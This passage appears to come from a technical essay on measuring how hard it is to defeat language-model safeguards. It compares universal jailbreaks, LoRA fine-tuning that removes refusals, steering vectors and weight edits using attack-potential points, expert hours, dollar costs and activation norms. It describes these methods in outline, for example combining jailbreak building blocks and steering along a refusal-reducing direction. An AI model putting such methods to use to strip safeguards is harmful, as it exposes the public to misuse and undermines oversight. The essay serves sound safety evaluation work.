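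The last two columns of the table apply the official points to two attacks. The first is a universal jailbreak of a closed model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one that took an expert just over seven hours to develop. The second is LoRA fine-tuning of an undefended open-weight model on public harmful data, which I assume takes less than a day.

| Factor | Official points | New universal jailbreak | Fine-tuning |
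|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 up to a day, 1 up to a week, 4 up to a month, 7 up to two months, 19 over six months | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 layman, 3 proficient, 6 expert, 8 experts in several fields | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 public, 3 restricted, 7 sensitive, 11 critical | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 unlimited, 1 easy, 4 moderate, 10 difficult | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 standard, 4 specialised, 7 bespoke, 9 several bespoke | 0 | 0 or 4 |
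| Total | | 7 | 3 or 7 |

Elapsed time covers both finding the attack and carrying it out. Window of opportunity measures how much access to the target the attack needs, including the risk that someone notices. The jailbreak gets a point for window of opportunity because the provider can monitor the account, while nobody monitors a downloaded model.

The jailbreak scores higher if a rented GPU counts as standard equipment, and the two attacks tie if it counts as specialised. The definitions allow either reading. The official worked example is no clearer, because its total doesn't match the table. A layman with easy access to a terminal guesses a numeric password in about 42 hours, and the attack is given a total of 1. Under the table, the time scores 1 and easy access scores 1, so the total should be 2.

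Both attacks score in the lowest band, "basic", which runs from 0 to 9. The next bands begin at 10, 14, 20 and 25. A product that a basic attack can defeat fails all five levels of the scheme's vulnerability assessment, so this result shows that the safeguards are weak but hardly distinguishes the two attacks. The time brackets are much too wide for language models, because ten minutes and seven hours both score 0.

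### Whether the points can be added

Adding points assumes that a factor two attacks share doesn't affect which one is harder. Suppose attack A takes a layman a month (4 points) and attack B takes an expert a day (6 points). If everything else is equal, the table ranks B as harder. That may be right for a downloaded model. But for a hosted model whose developer fixes weaknesses every two weeks, A takes too long and only B works. The window of opportunity has reversed their order, which adding the same number of points to both attacks can't do.

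Under Common Criteria, if the window of opportunity is too short for the attack, the evaluator enters "none" instead of a number, and the attack counts as impossible regardless of its other scores.

The points don't combine the way costs do either. An expert's extra pay grows with the length of the job, so the cost is a wage multiplied by time. Adding points could reproduce that multiplication if the scale were logarithmic, with each doubling of time adding the same number of points. But going from one month to two adds 3 points and going from two to four adds 6, so the time scale is closer to linear than logarithmic.

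The methodology acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and that the factors can often substitute for each other, as when expertise saves time. It also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, likewise says the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. I would use the five factors as a checklist and publish the score for each, because the total hides the judgements that decide the ranking.

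### Access as a condition

Access fits better as a condition on the comparison than as a number of points. Let $A_\ell$ be the set of attacks that are possible with access level $\ell$, and let $c(a)$ be the effort attack $a$ needs. The least effort at that level is

$$W(\ell)=\min_{a\in A_\ell} c(a).$$

Someone with the weights can do nearly everything an API customer can do to the same model, and more, so $W$ should be no higher for them. A developer can publish separate figures for API customers, customers with a fine-tuning API and people with the weights, without having to decide how many hours of work access to the weights is worth.

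The UK AI Security Institute found that experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, but about as fast as weakly defended closed ones.

### Hours of expert time

The institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute has found one for every system it has tested. For two leading models released six months apart, finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

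That ratio mixes two kinds of effort. The expert spent ten minutes applying an already public attack to the first model, but needed seven hours to invent one for the second. The experts had probably also improved in between, which would make the second model look easier to attack than it was.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) calls the institute's own attack times a "pretty rough metric". Attack time varies with the request as well as the model. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across providers, the time for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. These times come from a few specialists, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

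Newer models haven't clearly moved beyond this range. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI then fixed the specific attacks.

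The effort a developer spends looking for jailbreaks differs from the effort an outside attacker needs, because the attacker has to find only one weakness that the developer's search missed. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost around a million dollars at a dollar or two per hour.

### Dollars

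The costs of computation, API access and labor can in principle be added together in money. The most systematic recent figures for prompt attacks come from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

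| Model (July 2026) | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

Expert guidance raised the share of building-block combinations that worked on Grok from about 6% with random search to 77%, and on Gemini from about 2% to 46%. But an attacker who wants a single jailbreak for Grok can save at most $58 by hiring an expert, which wouldn't buy much of an expert's time. Both methods gave nearly the same ranking of the ten model-domain pairs by vulnerability, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Cheap random search therefore seems to be a fair guide to where an expert would succeed with the same building blocks.

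The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has the toolkit, and they are weak evidence about attacks outside it. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations is probably below 0.3%, since a higher share would produce 1,000 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. That supports a lower bound on the cost of random search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and the institute's pre-launch results on GPT-5.6 suggest that skilled people can succeed where the toolkit fails.

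Bounties also put a price on jailbreaks. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions without triggering moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). If someone claims the prize, at least one person thought the work was worth doing for that amount. An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the people who could break it may have had better-paid work.

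The best-known dollar figure for a fine-tuning attack is under $200, which a team spent to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so that figure is now mostly of historical interest. The UK AI Security Institute says only that basic techniques remove refusals from open-weight models "cheaply".

We can roughly estimate computing costs from the FLOPs totals, using the same assumed GPU speed and rent as above. The largest attack that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR used about $2.5\cdot10^{18}$ FLOPs, which would take seven hours and cost about $21. Searching for good settings with forty runs of that size would cost about $830, roughly the same as eight hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. These estimates only cover models with about 8 billion parameters, but they suggest that labour matters at least as much as computing for attacks on small open models.

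### The attacker's skill

The hours and dollars an attack takes depend on who is attacking. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to measure this by using language models as the attackers. They first removed the refusals of 22 open models by LoRA fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmful examples, because a model that refuses to help makes a poor attacker. They then tested these models against 29 targets, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four prompt attacks that imitate human methods, including PAIR and TAP. Each pair's score was the success rate of its best attack on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request.

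They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For each target, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success,

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\delta+b.$$

The median line has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, so an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The best attacker in the study scored about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap in log-odds is $0.49-1.39=-0.90$, and the predicted success rate is 9%.

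Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast how well human attackers will do. They gave the human a score of 0.898. By the formula, a human attacker would then succeed on about 64% of requests to a target scoring 0.80 and about 11% of requests to one scoring 0.95. On this forecast, people become poor attackers once models are clearly more capable than they are.

I doubt the forecast holds for real attackers. The fit leaves out four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than expected from their capability, so safety training can matter more than the capability gap. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. Davies attributes the large recent gains to companies' investment in safeguards. Timm and colleagues broke Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model than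 most of those 29 targets, by trying random combinations of fixed techniques, a search that hardly uses the attacker's intelligence.

The gap is more useful for comparing attackers that use the same method against the same target. A model's average attack success across targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. However, the scale covers only prompt attacks. It doesn't count the fine-tuning that made the attackers usable, even though this attack on open weights was a step towards a prompt attack on closed models.

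### From effort to expected harm

Seven hours is a lot of work for someone with an idle question but very little for someone planning a months-long project. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to account for this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. They convert the time it takes to get around safeguards into an estimate of the harm a developer should expect.

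The developer first hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests that a real project would need. The developer then plots the number of requests each member fulfills against the time spent. Bans are not enforced during this test. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the time spent for every ban the first team would have received.

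An uplift model then estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Let $a$ now be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people persist, and $p_A(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$ with assistant $A$. The risk and the uplift are

$$R(A)=aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)f_T(t)\,dt,\qquad U=R(A_{\text{post}})-R(A_{\text{none}}),$$

where $A_{\text{post}}$ is the assistant with safeguards and $A_{\text{none}}$ means no assistant. (The paper prints the risk with no assistant using the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which is probably a slip, since it defines a separate curve for this case.)

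The red team's result enters through a delay. If a person makes $Q$ requests per day and needs time $E(r)$ to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the success curve without safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress but later, and some people give up before they get there.

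Suppose 100 people a year attempt something, and those who persist long enough have a 10% chance of success. These numbers are invented to show how the model works:

| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 days | 1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 60 days | 20% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Safeguards add 90 days | 150 days | 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
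| Universal jailbreak found in 7 hours | 60 days and 7 hours | About 20% | About 2.0 | About 1.9 |

A safeguard that slows every request can remove most of the uplift, while one that falls to a universal jailbreak in seven hours removes almost none. The 40-fold increase from 10 minutes to seven hours barely changes the expected harm in this example. (A novice might need weeks to find the same jailbreak, and bans and patches would add more time.)

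Fine-tuning could go on the same scale, although Clymer and colleagues limit their case to models behind an API. For a downloaded model, $E(r)$ would be the time to fine-tune it once, however many requests follow. If that takes a novice two days, the project takes 62 days instead of 60. This is the only scale in this section that can measure a prompt attack that takes time on each request and a fine-tuning attack that takes time once in the same unit, without anyone choosing a conversion rate.

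The price is a long list of assumptions:

- Nobody causes large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant and its safeguards affect risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
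- People want a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues say some of these assumptions are false, but a developer can choose conservative values to compensate. The independence assumption worries me most, because one person's jailbreak can help everyone else. The assumption about time also leaves out people who are patient but lack the skill. $a$, $D$ and $f_T$ come largely from expert judgement, so an error in any of them could be larger than the difference between two attacks.

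The safety case also depends on the developer responding to jailbreaks. In one simulation, risk crossed the limit about three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A promise to act within one month was therefore enough, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make that promise.

### Why these figures go out of date

All of these scales depend on the tools and models available to attackers. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automates the search for universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so part of the work that had taken experts hours can now run without them. Open models, which attackers can fine-tune to comply with their requests, are also catching up with closed ones. On cyber tasks, the institute found that recent open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of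 six to ten months through most of 2025.

The capability-gap formula roughly estimates the effect. If the target stays at 0.80 on MMLU-Pro while the best available attacker improves from 0.62 to 0.80, the predicted success rate rises from 9% to 31%.

Defences also change. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, and the newer Astra refused 91.5%. A figure for expert hours should therefore include the date, the model version and a description of the attacker's tools.

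Publication can reduce the effort an attack takes faster than any of this. If the seven-hour jailbreak appeared online as a ready-made prompt, a layman could use it, and its attack potential would fall from 7 points to 1. Common Criteria notes that freely shared tools reduce the expertise an attack needs. Its smartcard method also scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, as GlobalPlatform explains.

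Language models need the same separation. If discovery takes $F$ hours, each reuse takes $g$ hours and $n$ people use the attack, the average effort per person is

$$\frac{F}{n}+g.$$

If an attack takes seven hours to discover and 10 minutes to reuse, the average over 100 people is about 14 minutes each, although the hundredth person needs only 10.

How long this lasts also depends on access. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly on closed models, because providers patch them, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms. These were enough to find the universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need better channels for outsiders to report such attacks, which would give others less time to reuse them. For an open-weight model, a published prompt or fine-tuning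 recipe keeps working on every copy already downloaded.

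## Measuring the size of the change inside the model

Hours, dollars and FLOPs measure the attacker's effort. Another approach measures how far an attack moves the model's activations or weights. Anyone with the weights can compute this without assumptions about wages or toolkits. But two changes of the same size can have very different effects, and some measures give different values for two copies of a model that behave identically.

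### Norms, rank and counts

The length of a steering vector $v$ is its Euclidean norm, and the Frobenius norm applies the same formula to a matrix. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between the attacked and the original weights, then

$$\|v\|=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\Delta W_{ij})^2}.$$

The vector (3, 4), for example, has length 5, and steering with it at magnitude $m=2$ adds a vector of length 10.

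A relative norm divides the size of the change by the size of the original. It is $\|\Delta h\|/\|h\|$ for activations and $\|\Delta W\|_F/\|W\|_F$ for weights. A steering vector of length 8 is a large change to an activation of length 10 (80%) and a small one to an activation of length 100 (8%).

Two other measures do not depend on length. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in which $\Delta W$ can change the layer's output. The share of parameters changed is the number of weights that differ from the original, divided by the total.

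Even for a single matrix, the Frobenius norm doesn't determine how far an edit can shift the layer's output. For an input of length 1, an edit of norm 1 that acts in a single direction can shift the output by up to 1. If the same norm is spread evenly over 100 directions, each has a singular value of 0.1, because $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$, so the edit can shift the output by at most 0.1.

### Where a vector acts and which way it points

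A language model consists of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

The effect of the same vector can vary greatly depending on the layer where it is applied. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered models towards personality traits such as narcissism. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect elsewhere.

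A relative norm corrects for the size of the activations, but the tester has to choose which activations to divide by. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's total output. A fixed vector has the same effect whether the attacker adds it to the MLP's output or to the total, because the model adds the MLP's output into the total. But its relative norm is 1.4 to 2.5 times as large if the tester divides by the MLP's output instead of the total.

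The direction of a change in the activations matters at least as much as its length. If a behaviour depends on how far the activations lie along some direction $\omega$, then a change $\Delta h$ affects it through the product $\omega^\top\Delta h$. Xu and colleagues model steering this way. With $\omega=(1,0)$, a change of (8, 0) gives a product of 8, while the equally long change (0, 8) gives 0 and leaves the behaviour as it was.

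Normalization layers further complicate the use of relative change as a measure. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. If an attacker doubles the input to a normalization layer, the relative change is 100%, but the layer's output stays the same. Adding a vector of the same length at right angles to the original activation is also a 100% change, but it turns the activation by 45 degrees.

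For the same reason, absolute lengths aren't comparable between models. Suppose a developer multiplies everything the model writes to the residual stream by 10. The normalization layers remove the factor, so the predictions don't change (apart from tiny numerical effects). But a steering vector of length 8 is now a tenth as large relative to the activations, so the attacker needs length 80 to get the same result.

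A longer vector isn't always a stronger attack either. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering grew steadily with the vector's magnitude only within a limited range, which differed between traits. Beyond that range, the model's yes-or-no answers drifted towards 50–50.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

The most serious objection to weight norms comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It applies to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

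$$\phi(z)=\max(z,0).$$

For any positive $\alpha$, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, so $\phi(\alpha z)=\alpha\phi(z)$. Now take a two-layer network with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If we multiply the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide the second by $\alpha$, we get

$$\phi(x\cdot\alpha\theta_1)\cdot\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\theta_2=\alpha\,\phi(x\cdot\theta_1)\cdot\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\theta_2=\phi(x\cdot\theta_1)\cdot\theta_2.$$

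The weights differ, but the function is the same for every input. Since $\alpha$ can be any positive number, every such network has infinitely many equivalent copies.

To see how this affects a comparison of attacks, suppose a network has one weight per layer, $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=3$, and we rescale it with $\alpha=10$. Attack A doubles the first weight and attack B doubles the second.

| | Original copy | Rescaled copy |
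|---|---|---|
| Weights $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ | 2, 3 | 20, 0.3 |
| Output for $x=1$ | 6 | 6 |
| Size of attack A | 2 | 20 |
| Size of attack B | 3 | 0.3 |
| Output after either attack | 12 | 12 |

A is the smaller edit on the original copy, but B is smaller by a factor of almost 70 on the rescaled copy. Yet the two copies behave identically before the attacks, and all four attacked networks behave identically too. The ranking still reverses after dividing by the norm of all the weights together, which gives 0.55 for A and 0.83 for B on the original copy, but 1.00 and 0.015 on the rescaled one.

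Dinh and colleagues were responding to the idea that a trained network generalizes better if it sits in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly increase its error. One standard measure, $\epsilon$-sharpness, is based on the largest increase in error that any weight change of norm up to $\epsilon$ can cause. Although Dinh and colleagues were not studying attacks, a defender would want to know roughly the same thing about an attacker with a limited weight budget. For small changes, $\epsilon$-sharpness is proportional to the greatest curvature of the error. Rescaling with $\alpha=10$ multiplies the curvature in the second layer's weights by 100 and divides it by 100 in the first. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent copy with arbitrarily large curvature.

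A promise that a model withstands "any edit of norm 0.3 to the first layer" is therefore easy to manipulate. In the example, adding 0.3 to $\theta_1$ raises the output by 0.9 in the original model but by only 0.09 in the rescaled copy. A developer could rescale the model and advertise the smaller figure without making the model any safer.

The argument also holds for networks with biases, since *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) extends the rescaling to include them. The paper also notes that weights just before batch normalization, a normalization layer common in image models, can grow or shrink without a compensating change in the next layer.

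Most current language models don't use plain ReLU, but they allow similar rescalings. Their MLPs usually have the form

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h)=W_d\big(\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\phi$ is some smooth function. Because $W_u$ enters linearly, multiplying it by 10 and dividing $W_d$ by 10 changes nothing, whatever $\phi$ is. Attention has even more freedom. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how a change to the matrix that produces "values" can cancel against one to the output matrix. The query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ affect attention only through the product $QK^\top$, so for any invertible matrix $S$ we can use

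$$\bar Q=QS,\qquad \bar K=K(S^\top)^{-1},\qquad \bar Q\bar K^\top=QK^\top.$$

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under certain rank conditions, replacements of these two kinds give all the equivalent parameters of grouped-query attention, the variant in Llama 3. (Llama also rotates queries and keys to encode word order, which rules out most choices of $S$ but not simple rescaling.)

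### Normalizing by layer or by neuron

A natural fix is to measure the change in each part of the network relative to that part's original size. In the example, attacks A and B each double one layer's weight, so the relative change in the edited layer is 100% for both attacks on both copies. The ranking no longer depends on $\alpha$, and the attacks correctly tie because they have the same effect.

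Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, went a step further and normalized by filter. In an ordinary layer, a filter is the set of weights that feed one neuron. They draw a random direction in which to disturb the network, then rescale it one filter at a time. If $w$ is a filter of the network and $u$ is the part of the random direction that applies to it, the rescaled part is

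$$u'=\frac{\|w\|}{\|u\|}\,u,$$

which has the same length as $w$. For an attack, the equivalent is to divide the change in each neuron's weights by the original norm of those weights.

Li and colleagues showed that the unnormalized version can be badly misleading. They trained the same image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 examples. The small-batch network looked much less sensitive to weight changes when trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, but more sensitive when trained with it. Yet the small-batch network did better on new images in both cases. The apparent sensitivity mostly reflected which network had smaller weights, even though batch normalization removed the effect of weight size on the output. After filter normalization, the differences in sensitivity were subtler and matched the test results. They also found that normalizing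 by filter worked better than normalizing by layer.

Neither method removes the problem completely, because one can rescale a single hidden neuron. Suppose an output neuron receives weights of 3 and 4 from two hidden ReLU neurons, so its filter has norm 5. If we multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output neuron's weights become 0.3 and 4, with norm 4.01. An attack that sets the first weight to zero has the same effect on both copies, but its relative size is $3/5=60\%$ on the original and $0.3/4.01\approx 7.5\%$ on the rescaled one.

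*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that a measure invariant to simple layer rescaling can still depend on other changes that preserve the function. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) compares normalization by weight, filter, layer and whole model, and concludes that the field still lacks an optimal method. Per-layer relative norms are still far better than raw ones. They work best for comparing edits to the same copy of a model, where the rescaling problem doesn't arise.

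### Counting changed parameters

Rank avoids the rescaling problem, because multiplying a matrix by 10 doesn't change its rank. The number of changed parameters also avoids it, at least under simple rescaling. But neither measure depends on how large the change is.

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, which also covers a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, counts how many weights differ after several kinds of modification:

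| Modification | Weights changed | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edits (three cases) | 119,300 to 564,740 | 0.02% to 0.11% |
| LoRA training | 477,539,617 | 96.66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 493,250,673 | 99.84% |

By this count, LoRA looks almost as invasive as full fine-tuning, though its main attraction is that it trains few parameters. Nearly every entry of the product $BA$ is nonzero, so adding it to $W$ changes nearly every weight. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, rank-16 LoRA can change 128 times as many numbers as it trains. The paper warns readers not to confuse the number of weights changed with the number of parameters trained or the amount of computation.

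The count can also depend on rounding. Saving a model in a common 16-bit format erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value, so the same training run could appear to change fewer parameters if the tester saves the model at lower precision. A separate LoRA run on the same model changed 69.16% of its weights. Rounding could explain some of that difference, as could a different choice of which matrices to adapt.

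For LoRA, a tester should report the rank and the number of trained parameters, and compute the norm from the product $BA$. The separate norms of $B$ and $A$ mean little, because multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the product unchanged.

### Steering vectors of equal length

Matching lengths can also give surprising results for activations. Bigelow and colleagues build a steering vector by averaging the activations for prompts that end in an answer typical of a trait, then subtracting the average for prompts that end in the opposite answer. Each prompt normally contains a single question, but in an exploratory test on Llama 3.1 8B, they added up to 128 answered examples before the question. More examples make the model show the trait more strongly, so one might expect them to produce stronger vectors too.

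The vectors became much longer after the first added example, then grew slowly in most layers. But when the researchers shortened the many-example vectors to the length of the single-question vector, their effect was weaker. Their direction also changed. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, fell sharply with the first added example.

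Bigelow and colleagues don't have an explanation. Perhaps part of the longer vector reflects the presence of earlier examples and does little to produce the trait. The result also depends on the normalization. At their original lengths, the many-example vectors would have pushed the activations further and might have had the stronger effect.

### One form for steering and weight changes

So far, steering vectors and weight edits have had separate measures. Xu and colleagues put them in the same form by asking what each one adds to a layer's output. The original layer computes $Wh_i+b$. Suppose an attacker changes the weights by $m\Delta W$ and the bias by $m\Delta b$. Subtracting the original output from the new one gives

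$$\Delta h=(W+m\Delta W)h_i+(b+m\Delta b)-(Wh_i+b)=m(\Delta W h_i+\Delta b).$$

Steering, LoRA and local fine-tuning (which trains the weights of selected layers directly) are special cases. The last column shows how many values each one sets in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

| Attack | What changes | Term added to the output | Values set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Bias | $m\Delta b$ | 4,096 |
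| LoRA, rank 16 | Weights | $mBAh_i$ | 131,072 |
| Local fine-tuning | Weights and bias | $m(\Delta Wh_i+\Delta b)$ | 16,781,312 |

The induced activation change, the vector $\Delta h$, has the same units for all three attacks, so a tester can compare its length and direction directly. The multiplier $m$ is not a common unit. For LoRA, $m=1$ means the full trained update, while for steering, the size of the change at $m=1$ depends on how long the attacker made the vector.

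As the table also shows, a steering vector adds the same term for every input, but a weight change adds a term that depends on $h_i$. For example, a rank-1 LoRA update with $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)^\top$ adds (0, 2) for the input (2, 0) and nothing for the input (0, 2). A steering vector of (0, 1) adds (0, 1) for both. The average length of the change over the two inputs is 1 for both methods. But if the first input comes from a harmful request and the second from an ordinary one, the LoRA update has its whole effect on the harmful request, where the attacker wants it.

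The equation is exact for one layer with a fixed input. When an attack changes several layers, the later ones also receive changed inputs, and the total becomes

$$\Delta h_{i+1}=\Delta W h_i+\Delta b+(W+\Delta W)\Delta h_i,$$

with $m$ absorbed into $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$. The last term carries forward the changes from earlier layers. For full fine-tuning, it is therefore easier to run both models and subtract their activations than to add up the effects of the weight changes.

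Xu and colleagues varied $m$ for all three kinds of change in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. They measured responses in log-odds, and the response curves had similar shapes. They tested personality, power-seeking and other concepts, and say that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored.

### When steering can imitate fine-tuning

Steering may not be able to do everything fine-tuning can, even though the two share a form. Adila and colleagues compared them using the gated MLP above. A small weight change alters the MLP's output through three terms, which involve $\Delta W_g h$, $\Delta W_u h$ and $\Delta W_d z$, where $z$ is the vector that $W_d$ multiplies. A small activation change $\Delta h$ before the MLP produces terms that match the first two, with $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$, but none that matches the third. Adding a vector after the MLP can supply the missing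 term.

This is a first-order result, so it ignores errors that grow with the square of the change. Those errors are negligible for a change of 1% but can be substantial for one of 50%. Adila and colleagues say the equivalence may not hold for large changes, which matters here because an attacker has no reason to keep the change small.

They also define an "oracle" shift, $h_{\text{FT}}-h_{\text{base}}$, which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. Adding it to the original activation reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly, but only because the shift can differ for every input. Practical steering has to compute the shift by some simple rule. Most of their experiments use a small trained function of the current activation, so the results don't show that one fixed vector can copy fine-tuning.

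Fine-tuning and linear steering can produce different functions even when the changes are small. Consider a block that outputs $x+F(x)$, where $F$ is ReLU. It turns 1 into 2 and leaves $-1$ unchanged. Fine-tuning the weights after $F$ gives $x+\alpha F(x)$, so with $\alpha=2$ the block turns 1 into 3 and still leaves $-1$ unchanged. Linear steering of the block's output gives $\beta(x+F(x))$. Turning 1 into 3 then requires $\beta=1.5$, which also turns $-1$ into $-1.5$. Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With $F$ fixed, fine-tuning cannot change the part of the output that bypasses the MLP, while steering has to change that part and the MLP's output together.

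In practice, the difference between steering and fine-tuning may be small. The steering method trained at most 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of its average accuracy on six reasoning tasks. Single trained vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 1.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B. But the models may still behave differently on other inputs, and none of these tasks tested refusal.

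### Expressing a prompt as an activation change

A prompt changes the model's activations but not its stored weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) compares an attention layer's output for the same token with and without some piece of context. If the output is $a$ without the context and $a+\delta$ with it, the next layer computes $W(a+\delta)$ instead of $Wa$.

The same result would follow from removing the context and adding a matrix $M$ to the weights, as long as $Ma=W\delta$. Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest Frobenius norm is

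$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_F=\frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|a\|}.$$

The weight change equivalent to adding the context has rank 1. If $W$ is the identity matrix, $a=(2,0)$ and the context adds $\delta=(0,1)$, this weight change has norm $1/2$. The norm measures the size of a prompt in the same units as a weight edit.

However, the weight change depends on $a$, so each token needs its own. In the example, the edit has no effect on a token whose activation is (0, 2), but the real prompt might shift that token too. A prompt therefore corresponds to a collection of temporary edits, and comparing their combined size with that of one permanent edit requires a rule for combining them. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to later blocks and other token positions, with additional changes to the biases, but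 leaves models trained on language to future work.

A simpler approach skips the equivalent weights and uses the activation difference itself. For a given layer and token, the tester computes

$$\frac{\|h_{\text{attack}}-h_{\text{base}}\|}{\|h_{\text{base}}\|}.$$

This measurement works for prompts, steering, fine-tuning and weight edits, provided the tester has the model's weights. The two runs need to be compared at a token they share. A sensible choice is the last token before the model's reply, which is usually the same formatting marker in both runs. Earlier tokens are less suitable because a suffix can't affect the tokens before it, and a rewritten request may share no words with the original. The tester also has to state which layer they measured and how they averaged over requests.

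### Why equal shifts can act differently

A suffix and a steering vector can both change the activations by 20% at that layer and token, but in different directions. If the suffix's shift has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the direction that reduces refusal and the steering vector's has 0.1, the suffix moves the activations nine times as far in that direction. Reporting this similarity along with the length of the shift would show the difference, but it requires knowing which direction reduces refusal.

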